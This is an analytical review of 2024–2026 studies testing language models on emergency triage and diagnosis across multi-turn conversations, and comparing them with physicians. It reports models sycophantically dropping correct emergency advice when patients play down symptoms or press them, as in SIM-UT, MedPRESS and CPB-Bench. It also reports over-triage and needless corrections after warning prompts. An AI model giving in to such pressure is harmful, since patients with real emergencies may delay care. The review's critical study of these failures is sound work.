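The team stopped each conversation at five checkpoints. The first came after four utterances, which cover the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming). The others came 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through the rest. At each checkpoint the model read the conversation so far and gave a level, without seeing its earlier answers.

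The main set has 425 conversations that language models generated from real emergency records, with roughly equal numbers at each level. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. For comparison, the models also labelled the 425 written records directly.

The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which runs on the same scale as the kappa in ER-Reason. A miss of one level costs 1, two levels cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16. Then:

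kappa = 1 − (average cost of the model's labels) / (average cost of the same labels shuffled among the patients)

Suppose there are five patients, one at each level, and a model assigns level 2 to the two most urgent and level 3 to the other three. Its penalties are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, an average of 1.2. Randomly shuffling its labels among the patients would give an average penalty of 2.4, so kappa is 1 − 1.2/2.4 = 0.5. The model perfectly separates the two most urgent patients from the other three, but it loses half the score because it uses only the middle of the scale.

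| Model | Written records | Simulated, first four utterances | Simulated, whole conversation | Clinician-written, first four | Clinician-written, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
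| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |

No model did significantly better with the whole conversation than with its first four utterances, and the two Qwen models did significantly worse on the simulated set. Turning on the models' reasoning modes didn't change this, and neither did prompting them to plan first or taking a majority vote over five answers.

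The models' labels cluster at levels 2 and 3. At every checkpoint, all six models under-triaged level 1 patients, who need help within minutes. They also tended to over-triage the least urgent patients, assigning them more urgency than their condition required.

Scores are higher on the clinician-written conversations and closer to those for the written records, although the patients are different. The set is also small, and some results seem to cover only 40 conversations, so a real improvement between checkpoints could easily go unnoticed.

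### Is this anchoring?

Srirag and colleagues edited the simulated conversations to find out which parts the models rely on. They shuffled the turns, deleted the first four utterances, moved those four to the end, or deleted turns from the middle. Deleting the opening lowered kappa at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21, while deleting later turns usually made little difference. They conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint.

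The last checkpoint is a better test of whether the models gave the chief complaint extra weight because it came first, since by then they had read everything. At that point, neither jumbling the turns nor moving the complaint to the end made a significant difference for any of the six models, which suggests that they did not. Deleting the complaint significantly lowered three models' scores, by 0.04 to 0.09.

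The later turns probably repeat much of what the opening contains. When the team asked the models to work out the chief complaint from the later turns alone, all six came fairly close. The edits therefore support a narrower conclusion, which is that the later turns didn't improve the labels. (Kappa could also stay the same while many individual labels changed.)

The models pick up warning signs in those later turns. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified 3.8 of the same red flags in each level 1 conversation, compared with 1.8 at level 5. Yet the models assigned less probability to the correct label as the conversation went on. Surprisal measures this as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct label. A model that gives each of the five levels 20% has a surprisal of 1.61. Qwen-3.5-27B's average rose from 2.51 to 3.71, which corresponds to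 a drop in its typical probability for the correct label from 8% to 2%.

Srirag and colleagues interpret this as a failure to integrate evidence that the models have extracted. However, the two results come from different models, because the team could measure surprisal only in the four open ones. Growing confidence alone can also raise surprisal. Suppose a model labels half the patients correctly. Early on, it gives the correct level a probability of 90% when its label is right and 5% when its label is wrong, for an average surprisal of 1.55. By the end, those probabilities are 99% and 0.5%, and the average surprisal is 2.65, even though the labels are the same.

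Gemma-4-31B fits that explanation. It has the highest kappa of the six models at every checkpoint on the simulated set, and the highest surprisal of the four open models, reaching 10.27 by the end. Becoming more confident in a wrong triage level is a serious fault, but it is different from moving away from the correct level.

### The same conversations, read by clinicians

Three people with emergency experience read 50 of the simulated conversations. At each checkpoint, they and the models could either assign a level or wait for more information. The experts' kappas were 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, GPT-5.5 scored 0.280, and the two smallest models scored close to zero.

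The experts also waited longer before giving a label. Most models gave theirs a quarter or half of the way through the remaining conversation, and Gemma-4-E4B gave 38.5% of its labels after the first four utterances. Waiting would probably not have helped the models much, because their labels were no better at the end of the conversation.

The conversations might lack information that the records contain. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced 375 of the 425 conversations. One language model plays the nurse, another plays the patient, and a third holds the full record and supplies vital signs when the nurse asks for them. Even simulated nurses set to follow guidelines strictly averaged only 2.88 vital-sign checks. The simulated patient is given the complaint, the pain level and a personality, but not the accompanying symptoms. It may therefore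 have invented answers unrelated to the recorded triage level, and a model that relied on those answers would get worse as the conversation went on.

The experts' scores are the best evidence against this, because the experts read the same text. A kappa of 0.92 also doesn't require near-perfect labels. With equal numbers of patients at each level, someone who misses by one level on a third of them and is right about the rest will score about 0.92. The recorded labels contain errors too. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% met the definition of mistriage, including 3.3% that were under-triaged.

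The conversations may also contain cues to the label. In the original TriageSim corpus, level 1 conversations average 9.95 utterances and the other levels between 11.46 and 12.21. The nurse's questions could be another cue, since a simulated nurse who suspects an emergency will ask different ones. The models could have used these cues as well, so the cues alone don't explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues guarded against such cues more carefully in the system that produced the other 50 conversations. They withheld the recorded level and all later events from both speakers, and tied each fact the patient reveals to an entry in the record.

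The experts, who became co-authors of the paper, never saw the labels but may have known that the set was balanced, which would have given them an advantage over the models. A reader who expects as many patients at levels 1 and 5 as at level 3 will use the whole scale. The models had no reason to expect a balanced set, and in the original TriageSim corpus two-thirds of the conversations are at level 2 or 3.

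These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but it is large enough that the models probably did miss evidence in the text. The experts had worked in emergency departments for only three months, one year and two years, so they weren't an unusually strong comparison group. Having outside clinicians label every conversation at every checkpoint would help. We don't know how the experts would have scored after four utterances, so we can't tell how much the rest of the conversation helped them.

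### Advice that doesn't survive the reply

The models in that study never had to defend a label to a patient who disliked it. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots whose users often have good reasons to avoid a hospital, such as cost or a lost day's work. One coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, one supports teachers and parents of children with hearing problems in South Africa, and one screens people in India for a breathing programme. Each ran on a ChatGPT or Claude model and, separately, on MedGemma. Another language model simulated users, based on real ones, in conversations of up to ten turns.

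One of the Kenyan scenarios is close to the headache case, with a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has a headache and blurry vision. In the three cases below, the chatbot first gave correct emergency advice and then withdrew it:

| Warning sign | How the user played it down | Reply before the fixes | Replies after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer movements from the baby at 32 weeks | She felt a few small movements earlier, and babies sleep a lot | This can be normal | Kept the emergency advice for seven turns |
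| Bleeding at 18 weeks | It came after sex and has stopped | Usually not a problem | Kept the emergency advice through six attempts |
| Possible meningitis after a child's ear infection | The light bothers him less now | The infection could be clearing up | Refused to reassure the parent seven times, but advised only a clinic or pharmacy soon |

In Kenya, the model initially kept its emergency advice in 2 of the 9 scenarios where the user played down a symptom. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all 9. The third case in the table shows that consistent advice can still be inadequate, because a child with possible meningitis needs more than advice to visit a pharmacy soon.

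Some of the failures came from the software around the model, not from the model's medical judgment. The software closed a conversation when the user sent a polite "thanks", even though a safety concern was still open. In another case, the chatbot asked for a clinician to review the conversation, but the software sent the user back to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of a person. Better prompts couldn't fix either problem, and a reader of the transcript might have blamed the model for both.

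The improvement from 2 of 9 to all is hard to interpret as a measured effect because the team kept adding scenarios between rounds. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot also carried over details from one simulated user to the next, at one point addressing a farmer as a new mother. The study is better evidence that deployed chatbots can withdraw emergency advice than of how often they do.

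### Pressure over five turns

In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) measured how often models give unsafe replies when a patient presses them to agree with an unsafe belief, such as that stroke symptoms can wait until morning. They wrote 600 conversations with a fixed script, and a physician checked the safe answer for each. Twenty models replied under four prompts, and an LLM judge marked every reply as safe, unsafe or ambiguous.

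| Turn | What the patient does | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the problem and states the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Says it was fine last time | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says friends or family think the model is overreacting | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites an article, video or post | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands that the model agree | 75.7% |

The models could usually give the safe answer, and did so in 84.3% of their first replies. After a single message about the patient's own experience, most of those safe answers were gone. The lower figure at turn 3 doesn't show a recovery, because 46.3% of the replies at that turn were ambiguous, and an ambiguous reply still leaves the patient free to wait.

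Of the three types of conversation, models did worst on resistance to urgent care, where they agreed with the unsafe belief in 55.5% of replies and at least once in 91.0% of conversations. They did better on demands for medication, but still gave in at least once in 82.1% of those conversations.

The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-Mini agreed with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies overall and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 66.1%. Most of the others are small or older open models. An instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the average rate from 58.0% to 43.9%. Reasoning delayed the first unsafe reply by an average of 1.8 turns in GPT-OSS-20B but brought it forward by 0.4 turns in Phi-4-Mini.

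The script also makes the later turns hard to interpret, because the patient sends the same five messages whatever the model writes. If the model gives in at turn 2, the patient spends three more messages arguing for a position the model has already accepted, with that agreement in the conversation history. The judge counts a reply as unsafe if it offers a way to delay, even if it includes warnings. This rule is sensible for a possible stroke, but it groups a cautious "wait an hour, and go if it gets worse" with plain reassurance.

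Ordinary patients put models under much less pressure. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, collected 692 English and Chinese consultations, some real and some acted, in which the patient does something that makes safe advice harder. Their benchmark, CPB-Bench, has four kinds of difficulty, and the model has to write the doctor's next reply:

| What the patient does | Dialogues | GPT-5 failures | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failures | Llama-3.1-8B failures |
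|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts an earlier statement | 91 | 2 | 7 | 24 |
| States a false medical claim as fact | 65 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Proposes a diagnosis or treatment for themselves | 275 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Refuses or questions the recommended care | 261 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The 11 models each failed between 2 and 68 times in total, or in 0.3% to 9.8% of dialogues. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to 8% of the patients who resisted care in CPB-Bench, while in MedPRESS it agreed with the unsafe belief in 43.0% of its replies. The two studies define failure differently, but much of the gap is probably because MedPRESS puts the model under repeated pressure, while CPB-Bench tests one reply to a patient who wasn't trying to make it fail.

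Li and colleagues used a simulated patient to continue the 189 CPB-Bench conversations in which models had failed, and the models corrected only 4 of their mistakes.

### Playing it down or getting better?

Mittal and colleagues describe their users as minimising symptoms without adding clinical information. That description fits a woman who says the bleeding is only a tiny amount and she doesn't want to waste anyone's time. It fits less clearly when she says the bleeding has basically stopped, or when a parent reports that light bothers a child less than before, because those are new observations. A model that ignored them would fail to update its reasoning.

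Reassuring updates don't justify much of a change. Suppose the flashing lights have raised the headache patient's chance of pre-eclampsia to 40%, and she then writes that they have stopped. If that happens within the hour in 60% of women with pre-eclampsia and 90% of women with migraine, the likelihood ratio is 0.67. Her odds fall from 0.67 to 0.44, a probability of 31%. The model should lower its estimate but still send her to hospital, because a 31% chance of a condition that could kill her is far too high to leave until morning.

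A safe reply therefore depends on what kind of message she sends:

| Her reply to "go to hospital now" | What it adds | A safe response |
|---|---|---|
| "It's probably just tiredness" | Nothing about her condition | Keep the advice and explain the reason briefly |
| "My husband has the car until nine" | A practical obstacle | Keep the advice and help her find another way, such as an ambulance |
| "The lights have stopped" | Weak evidence of improvement | Acknowledge it, and explain that she still needs a check today, now |
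| "The maternity unit checked my blood pressure, urine and blood, and sent me home" | Strong evidence, from an examination | Lower the urgency and list the symptoms that should bring her back |

The tests that reward firmness leave out cases where the model should back down. In MedPRESS, all 200 conversations about urgent symptoms require care, so a model that never backs down would get full marks. Mittal and colleagues count it as a success that one chatbot kept its emergency advice after the user's midwife had advised otherwise. That may be right if the midwife only sent a quick text message, but the chatbot could have asked whether she had examined the woman and listened to the baby's heartbeat, and it should have taken that into account if she had.

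Li and colleagues come closer to testing the difference. They edited children's consultations so that a parent reports a symptom and then says the child is well, or the other way round. The model should ask which is true. When the symptom came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the contradiction 19 times and GPT-5 ignored it 7 times. When the symptom came second, Claude ignored it 5 times and GPT-5 once. Ignoring a late report that the child is well may be harmless if the model still treats the child as ill, but the model hasn't found out what the parent actually observed.

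Patients can also play down a warning sign while they report it. In one real exchange, a patient told the doctor that their diabetes was under control, with a blood sugar of 800. In mg/dL, the usual unit, a reading that high is an emergency unless it's a mistake. Li and colleagues added 50 abnormal measurements of this kind to consultations. GPT-4 failed to challenge the patient's view in 31 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2. The models sometimes told the patient the value was fine and sometimes moved on to the next question.

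### What it costs to insist

A developer could respond to all this by telling the model to be more suspicious. Li and colleagues tried it by warning models about the four kinds of failure in advance. They also ran the models on 352 ordinary dialogues to count unnecessary corrections, in which the model objects to something that was fine:

| Model | Failures before | Failures after the warning | Unnecessary corrections before | Unnecessary corrections after |
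|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 10 | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 29 | 4 | 141 |

An LLM judge made the following counts without a human checking each one, so they differ from the failures reported earlier. For DeepSeek-chat, the warning prevented failures in about 1% of the difficult dialogues and added needless corrections to 16% of the ordinary ones. Asking the model to reason step by step was worse in several cases, and raised GPT-4o-mini's failures from 16 to 40. A needless correction usually harms the patient less than a missed emergency, but ordinary conversations are far more common.

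The same trade-off appears in triage. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool each complete case in a single message in January 2026. The tool had to choose between staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) and over-triaged cases that needed only home care in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%).

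The 64 emergency responses come from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the tool never under-triaged. When it over-triaged, it usually advised an ordinary doctor's appointment, and it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

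Extra information sometimes made the tool less safe. It never under-triaged ketoacidosis from the symptoms alone, but did so in 5 of 16 responses when the message included the laboratory results that confirm it, apparently because the values looked mild. For a man with suicidal thoughts who had considered taking pills, the tool showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message had no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer, so the tool was clearly inconsistent.

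Ramaswamy and colleagues also added remarks that played down the symptoms, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, or that raised a false alarm. In borderline cases, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The physicians still considered 30 of the 32 shifted answers acceptable.

Newer models have done better on single messages, at least for breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, reports under-triage in 4.7% of responses for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The cases differ from Ramaswamy's, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference is due to better models.

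Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, cite the ChatGPT Health figures as a reason to test triage in stages. Their cases reveal the patient's information over one to three rounds, and after each the right response is to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit or recommend urgent care. These are some of the results on 269 rounds, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do:

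| Model | Urgent cases not sent to urgent care | Other cases sent to urgent care | Professional care recommended too early or needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 0.5% | 44.7% |

GPT-5.5 looks safest in the first column, but the second shows what that costs. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages need urgent care. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would miss about 5 emergencies and send 157 other people to urgent care. Claude Opus 4.7 would miss about 7 and send 79. GPT-5.5 would therefore catch two more emergencies at the price of 78 extra urgent visits, or about 40 visits for each. That might be a good exchange for possible strokes, and a poor one for a crowded hospital where the extra patients delay treatment for everyone else.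 (The test has only 51 urgent rounds, so the two models' miss rates differ by just two cases.)

With the short instruction, accuracy on a set of 62 public cases averaged 73.9% at the last round and 58.4% over all rounds. This seems to contradict the plateau that Srirag and colleagues found, but the last rounds may be easier, because in many early rounds the right response is to ask a question, which models seldom do. The model also receives everything the patient has disclosed so far as one message, without its own earlier replies. The benchmark therefore tests whether advice fits the information available, but not whether a model will withdraw advice it has already given.

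When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, and most often recommended a non-urgent visit instead. Asking is one of the few ways to reduce both missed emergencies and needless visits at the same time. If at turn 1 the chatbot had asked the woman with the headache whether she might be pregnant, it could have told her then to go to hospital at once if she saw flashing lights.

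## How do models compare with physicians as a case unfolds?

Clinicians did far better than every model in the triage conversations that Srirag and colleagues tested. But in two 2026 studies in *Nature* and *Science*, models matched or outperformed physicians on cases that develop over several stages or visits. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study set up the comparison.

### Three ways to compare

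The simplest design is to grade a model's reply against what a physician wrote at the same point in the case, as Munnangi and Savage did with forum threads. This uses real patients' questions and requires no additional physicians. But a model can't score higher than the physician, because the physician's reply is treated as the correct answer.

Researchers can instead give a model and a physician the same partial evidence at the same checkpoint and score both against a separate standard, such as the final diagnosis, so that either can score higher. Because both have the same facts, a difference between them comes from how they interpret those facts. The design doesn't test whether either would have found the facts, since someone else has already questioned the patient and ordered the tests.

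In the third design, the model and the physician each carry out a whole consultation, and specialists rate both without knowing which is which. This design is the closest to practice because it includes deciding what to ask and explaining the plan. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because the model and the physician may gather different facts. If the physician asks about pregnancy and the model doesn't, specialists can't tell from the final plan alone whether a fault came from poor questioning or poor judgment.

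The same two replies can rank differently depending on how they are marked and what the question was. In the headache case, a model that leaves out the physician's warning about ibuprofen loses half a point when marked against the physician's reply. Specialists comparing the two replies might still prefer the model's plan if it also gives a dose of paracetamol and says when to repeat the blood pressure reading. If the question was only what might be wrong with the patient, both could get full marks.

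### Three visits with a physician or with AMIE

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. The physicians had a median of nine years' experience after their training. *Nature* published the final version of the paper in June 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*.

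Trained actors played each of 100 invented patients twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. Each run had three text chats about two days apart, which stood in for visits weeks or months apart. At the second and third visits, the actor reported how the symptoms had changed and how well the treatment had worked, and there were new test results to discuss. The scenarios cover 50 conditions, such as asthma, migraine and lung cancer. Each condition has two scenarios, one of which is harder because the patient gives inconsistent information, has several diseases, or both.

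After every visit, AMIE and the physician filled in the same questionnaire, listing possible diagnoses, tests, treatments and follow-up. Both could consult 627 guidelines from NICE and BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians. Specialists in the relevant field then rated the chats and the questionnaires.

AMIE has two parts, both built on Google's Gemini models. The Dialogue Agent chats with the patient, and the Mx Agent ("Mx" is shorthand for management) works out what to do. They share a record that persists from visit to visit and has three main fields:

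1. A summary of the patient, including symptoms the patient has denied.
2. A list of possible diagnoses, with the most probable first.
3. The current plan, covering tests, treatments and follow-up.

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* contains the prompts that update this record. The summary prompt contains instructions to change whatever needs changing, leave the rest alone if the patient has said nothing new, and note any progression between visits. These instructions are close to this field's definition of good updating. The diagnosis prompt includes the previous list, so AMIE's earlier judgment could influence its next one, as Qwen3-8B's did in Zeng and Zhang's experiments.

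To update the plan, the Mx Agent searches the guidelines and reads about six of them in full. It writes four drafts and merges them into one plan, which takes around 80 seconds. The chat continues meanwhile, so the plan can lag a few messages behind. If the woman with the headache mentioned her pregnancy, advice to take ibuprofen might stay in the recorded plan for a few more turns. The Dialogue Agent would still see her message and could depart from the plan. The Mx Agent writes a final plan at the end of each visit.

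### What the specialists scored

The scores changed between the preprint and the final version, because the team went from one specialist per case to three and took the median rating. The *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the paper, includes the revised results for each visit. These are some of them, as the percentage of plans that the specialists rated favourably, with AMIE first and the physicians second ("n.s." marks differences that weren't statistically significant):

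| Rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| No significant error | 96 / 90 (n.s.) | 96 / 91 (n.s.) | 98 / 89 |
| Recommends appropriate tests | 83 / 72 (n.s.) | 94 / 75 | 92 / 79 |
| Avoids inappropriate tests | 91 / 82 (n.s.) | 91 / 86 (n.s.) | 88 / 90 (n.s.) |
| Tests precise enough | 98 / 87 | 99 / 82 | 98 / 82 |
| Recommends appropriate treatments | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
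| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Treatments follow the guidelines | 91 / 78 | 93 / 75 | 97 / 79 |
| Chose applicable guidelines | 91 / 87 (n.s.) | 92 / 94 (n.s.) | 91 / 92 (n.s.) |

With 15 ratings at three visits, there were 45 comparisons. AMIE did significantly better in 26 of them and the physicians in none.

The paper's main claim is more modest. It is that AMIE was non-inferior to the physicians in management reasoning, meaning not worse by more than some margin that would matter. The statistical account in the peer review file describes only tests for a difference and gives no margin. The claim still follows where AMIE scored significantly higher, but it is less secure where the scores were similar. At the third visit, for example, AMIE alone avoided inappropriate tests in 7 of the 100 scenarios and the physician alone did so in 9. With that many scenarios,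 the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 10 points in the physicians' favour to 6 in AMIE's.

The largest gaps are in precision, which means naming the drug, dose, route and duration rather than just "an antibiotic." Precise plans are useful, especially to patients who read their own notes. But the physicians typed their plans into a blank form. In a clinic, some of this gap would probably disappear, because hospital ordering software often fills in standard doses and pharmacists check them. The gap in appropriate treatments is harder to discount. At the second visit, AMIE recommended appropriate treatment in 90% of scenarios and the physicians in 62%.

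### What the referees objected to

The preprint reported that a difference of 100% against 98% in appropriate follow-up was highly significant, and one referee asked how it could be. The difference rested on two patients, too few for it to be highly significant. The team traced the result to a software error that affected 5 of the 45 tests, and corrected it.

Another asked whether the raters agreed, which led the team to switch from one rater to three. In the preprint, with one rater, AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness was significant only at the first visit (88% to 74%), and the team concluded that the physicians had caught up. With three raters, the lead was significant at every visit. Taking the median of three ratings also raises high scores, because it removes isolated bad marks. If each of three raters independently approved 88% of plans, a majority would approve 96%.

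The team also reported that agreement between raters was "almost perfect" on 41 of 46 ratings, meaning a kappa above 0.8. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The kappa measures whether raters agreed that AMIE was at least as good as the physician, and a tie counts as a yes. Raters who ignored the case and said yes at random 95% of the time would agree with each other 90.5% of the time. The version of kappa that the team used assumes that chance alone gives 50% agreement, so their score would be:

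(0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81

A high kappa here doesn't establish that the specialists agreed on which plans were good.

The most serious objection concerned the physicians. The team shared two scenarios in full, and the referee thought the physician in one of them, a case of rheumatoid arthritis, jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions. Other doctors who saw the chat were also concerned. The team replied that it had chosen the two scenarios to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that physicians vary in real practice too. It later agreed to release all 120 scenarios (20 of them used only for development) with AMIE's chats and answers. It won't release the physicians' chats, because that would require a new agreement with each physician. Outsiders therefore won't be able to check whether the physicians were working as they normally would, and if they weren't,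 AMIE's lead over them means little.

The study's design partly addresses two other concerns. AMIE stores a summary of each patient, so a referee asked whether the physicians could keep notes. They could, and they could also reread the chats from earlier visits, so poor memory is unlikely to explain their lower scores. The physicians were also working with guidelines from the UK, where none of them were from, which put them at some disadvantage on the guideline ratings. However, they could read the guidelines for as long as they liked after each chat. They were as good as AMIE at choosing the right guidelines but worse at writing treatment plans that followed them.

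A referee also found an error in AMIE's written reasoning, which recommended teaching a patient with depression about the symptoms of heart attack and stroke. The error didn't reach the final plan. The referee wanted to know how often such errors happen and how often they reach the plan. The team answered that checking would require clinicians to read more than 1,200 long passages of reasoning, and left it to future work.

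### Does any rating isolate revision?

A good plan at the second visit doesn't prove that the earlier advice was properly revised. Suppose the woman with the headache returns with a blood pressure of 160/110 and protein in her urine. A doctor who had never met her could write an excellent plan from those results, and a specialist would approve it even if it didn't withdraw the first visit's advice to take ibuprofen.

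The physicians' score for overall appropriateness rose by 9 points between the first visit and the third, while AMIE's rose by 3. This difference doesn't show that the physicians were better at revising, because AMIE started at 95% and could gain at most 5 points. The specialists could also see all three visits when they rated each one, so they may have judged the first plan partly by what happened later.

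Two of the ratings come closer to measuring whether reasoning is updated. One covers monitoring and adjusting the plan, and the other covers remembering important information from earlier visits. In the preprint, ties on monitoring and adjustment became rarer with each visit, and preferences for AMIE and for the physicians both became more common at later visits. This suggests the rating captures something that matters more as a case goes on. However, it combines arranging future checks with changing the plan, and the memory rating covers only the first step towards acting on earlier information.

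A simulated version of the study provides better evidence that plan quality and adjustment are different things. At the referees' request, the team reran the 100 scenarios with a language model as the patient and another as the judge. It compared three models, each with a simple prompt and with AMIE's full set-up. Here are the shares of visits that the judge rated favourably:

| Model | Adjustment, simple prompt | Adjustment, full set-up | Plan appropriate, simple prompt | Plan appropriate, full set-up |
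|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.0% | 82.3% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| The version trained for AMIE | 59.0% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.3% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |

For the two older models, the full set-up improved monitoring and adjustment by 14 to 15 points but improved the plan by less than 3 points. A study that measured only the quality of the plan would have missed most of the improvement.

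The table also led one referee to ask whether newer models had already made AMIE unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt did better on both measures than the full system from the main study. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patient and acted as the judge, and language models tend to favour their own output, so the size of its lead is doubtful. The team still accepted the general point, and its revised discussion presents the testing method as the lasting contribution, along with evidence of what was possible at the time.

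Measuring revision on its own would require marking which parts of the first plan the new results undermine and which they support. One could then count how many undermined parts AMIE withdrew and how many supported parts it kept. These counts would be much like the correction and loss rates in MINT. The released scenarios and answers should make this possible for AMIE, but people outside the team can't do the same for the physicians without their chats and answers.

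### The same emergency patients at three stages

Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the second design, with the same evidence for both sides. They took 79 emergency cases from a Boston hospital and divided each into three stages: triage on arrival, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, two attending physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, listed possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. *Science* published the study in April 2026, and these are the preprint's figures for how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

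| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model was ahead of both physicians at every stage. Its lead over Physician 1 shrank from 11 points at triage to 4 at admission. Its lead over Physician 2 was 18 points at triage, 19 at the next stage and 11 at admission.

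At triage, o1 was right about 9 more of the 79 patients than Physician 1 was. That difference could be chance, depending on how often the two were right about the same patients. If only o1 was right about 15 patients and only the physician about 6, two equally good diagnosticians would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. The comparison also can't establish much about physicians in general, because it included only two, and they differed from each other by 6 to 10 points.

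The stages make it possible to ask who improved most as evidence arrived. At triage, o1 missed 27 diagnoses, and by admission it was right about 11 more patients than before. Physician 1 missed 36 at first and gained 17, and Physician 2 missed 41 and gained 16:

- o1: 11 / 27 = 41%
- Physician 1: 17 / 36 = 47%
- Physician 2: 16 / 41 = 39%

These are net gains, so they don't show whether o1 or the physicians later dropped any correct diagnoses. The cases o1 missed at triage were probably harder, too. Still, nothing here suggests that o1 was better at using new information. It was more accurate at the start, perhaps because it can recall more diseases that fit a few early clues. That is valuable at triage, where decisions are urgent and information is limited, but it is a different skill from updating a diagnosis.

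Developers have released far stronger models than these two since 2024, and I know of no reason to expect the newer ones to do worse on this task.

### Weakest at the start

A study published in *JAMA Network Open* in the same month seems to contradict this. Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette moved in stages from possible diagnoses to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment, and the earlier stages remained in the models' context.

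Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. But the models failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. The hospital group concluded that such models aren't ready for unsupervised clinical use.

Both studies found that models did worst at the start of a case, though their headline findings differ. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1 was right for 66% of patients at triage and 80% at admission. The physicians also did worst at triage, and the gap between their triage and later accuracy was wider than o1's, so o1's lead over them was largest at triage. Rao and colleagues compared models with the manual's answers, not with physicians, so their results don't show whether the early stage is harder for models than for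 doctors.

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the remaining gap between 66% right and more than 80% wrong. In the emergency study, a list scored high if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that medical students in the other study marked the answers against the manual, which can list several diseases to consider. A strict marker would fail a list that left one out.

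Suppose the manual expects five diseases and a model includes each of them 70% of the time, independently. It would include all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so it would fail 83% of the time. It would still name the patient's actual disease in 70% of cases, so the same lists would look poor in the study that requires all five diseases and good in the one that requires only the actual disease. Most physicians would also struggle to reproduce a manual's full list from memory.

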